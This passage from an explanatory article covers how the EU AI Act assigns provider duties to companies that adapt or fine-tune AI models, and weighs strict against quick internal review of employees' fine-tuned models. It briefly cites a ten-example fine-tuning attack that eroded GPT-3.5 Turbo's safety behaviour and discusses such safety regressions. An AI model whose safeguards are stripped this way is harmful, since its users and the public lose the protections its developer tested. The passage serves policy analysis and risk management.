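Article 25 covers high-risk systems, including many used to recruit, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The HR assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only answered questions about leave. Adapting it to rank applicants would have made the company its provider, with duties such as managing risks, documenting the system and arranging human oversight.

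The original provider normally has to supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Microsoft's list of unsupported uses might count as ruling them out, so a customer that ignored the list could take on a provider's duties with little help in meeting them.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 say that someone who modifies such a model should count as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

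Small fine-tuning jobs come nowhere near a third. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Fine-tuning doesn't change N much, so the comparison depends almost entirely on D. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Three epochs on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each come to 1.5 million, or one ten-millionth of that. To reach a third, a customer would need about five trillion tokens.

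The computing power used for fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much safety is lost, as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief based on that experiment, urged governments to focus on how people use customized models. Article 25 takes this approach for high-risk uses. For an ordinary office assistant, the original developer remains the provider, even though it tested the model before the customer changed it, and the customer usually has no duty under the general-purpose rules to test the customized version. Other laws still apply, including employment and data-protection law. Microsoft, for example, treats the customer as the controller of the personal data used for tuning.

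The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027. Employers should check which date is in force before making plans.

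### The case against heavy control

Strict controls on every fine-tuned model would take a lot of staff time. For example, if a company had 5,000 licensed users and 2% of them tuned a model each quarter, reviewing all 100 models for six hours each would take 600 hours, more than one full-time employee could provide in a quarter. If only the ten riskiest models got the full review and the rest got an automatic test and 20 minutes of reading, the total would be 90 hours.

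Many safety regressions will do little harm. If an accountant's spreadsheet assistant becomes willing to write insults, the accountant probably won't ask for any, and could find them elsewhere. The danger is greater when the public can use the model, when it can take actions by itself, or when its users may be vulnerable. Under a rule that treats all these cases alike, most of the effort goes to the cases with the least harm to prevent.

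Delay is a more serious objection, because it can make people hide what they are doing. Staff already use chatbots in ways their employers prohibit, and researchers cite official paperwork as one reason for shadow IT. The share of regressions a company catches is the share of makers who submit their models multiplied by the share of regressions the review finds in those models. A strict review that finds 90% of regressions in submitted models but attracts only 40% of makers would catch 36% of all regressions, while a quicker one that finds 70% and attracts 80% of makers would catch 56%.

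Nobody appears to have measured how much slow approval increases hidden fine-tuning, so the real shares could make either process the better one. The calculation also assumes that hidden models are no riskier than the others, but people working with sensitive data may have the most reason to avoid a review. If so, a company would need to make the quick route attractive to them in particular, perhaps by offering to run the test for them and return the results the same day.
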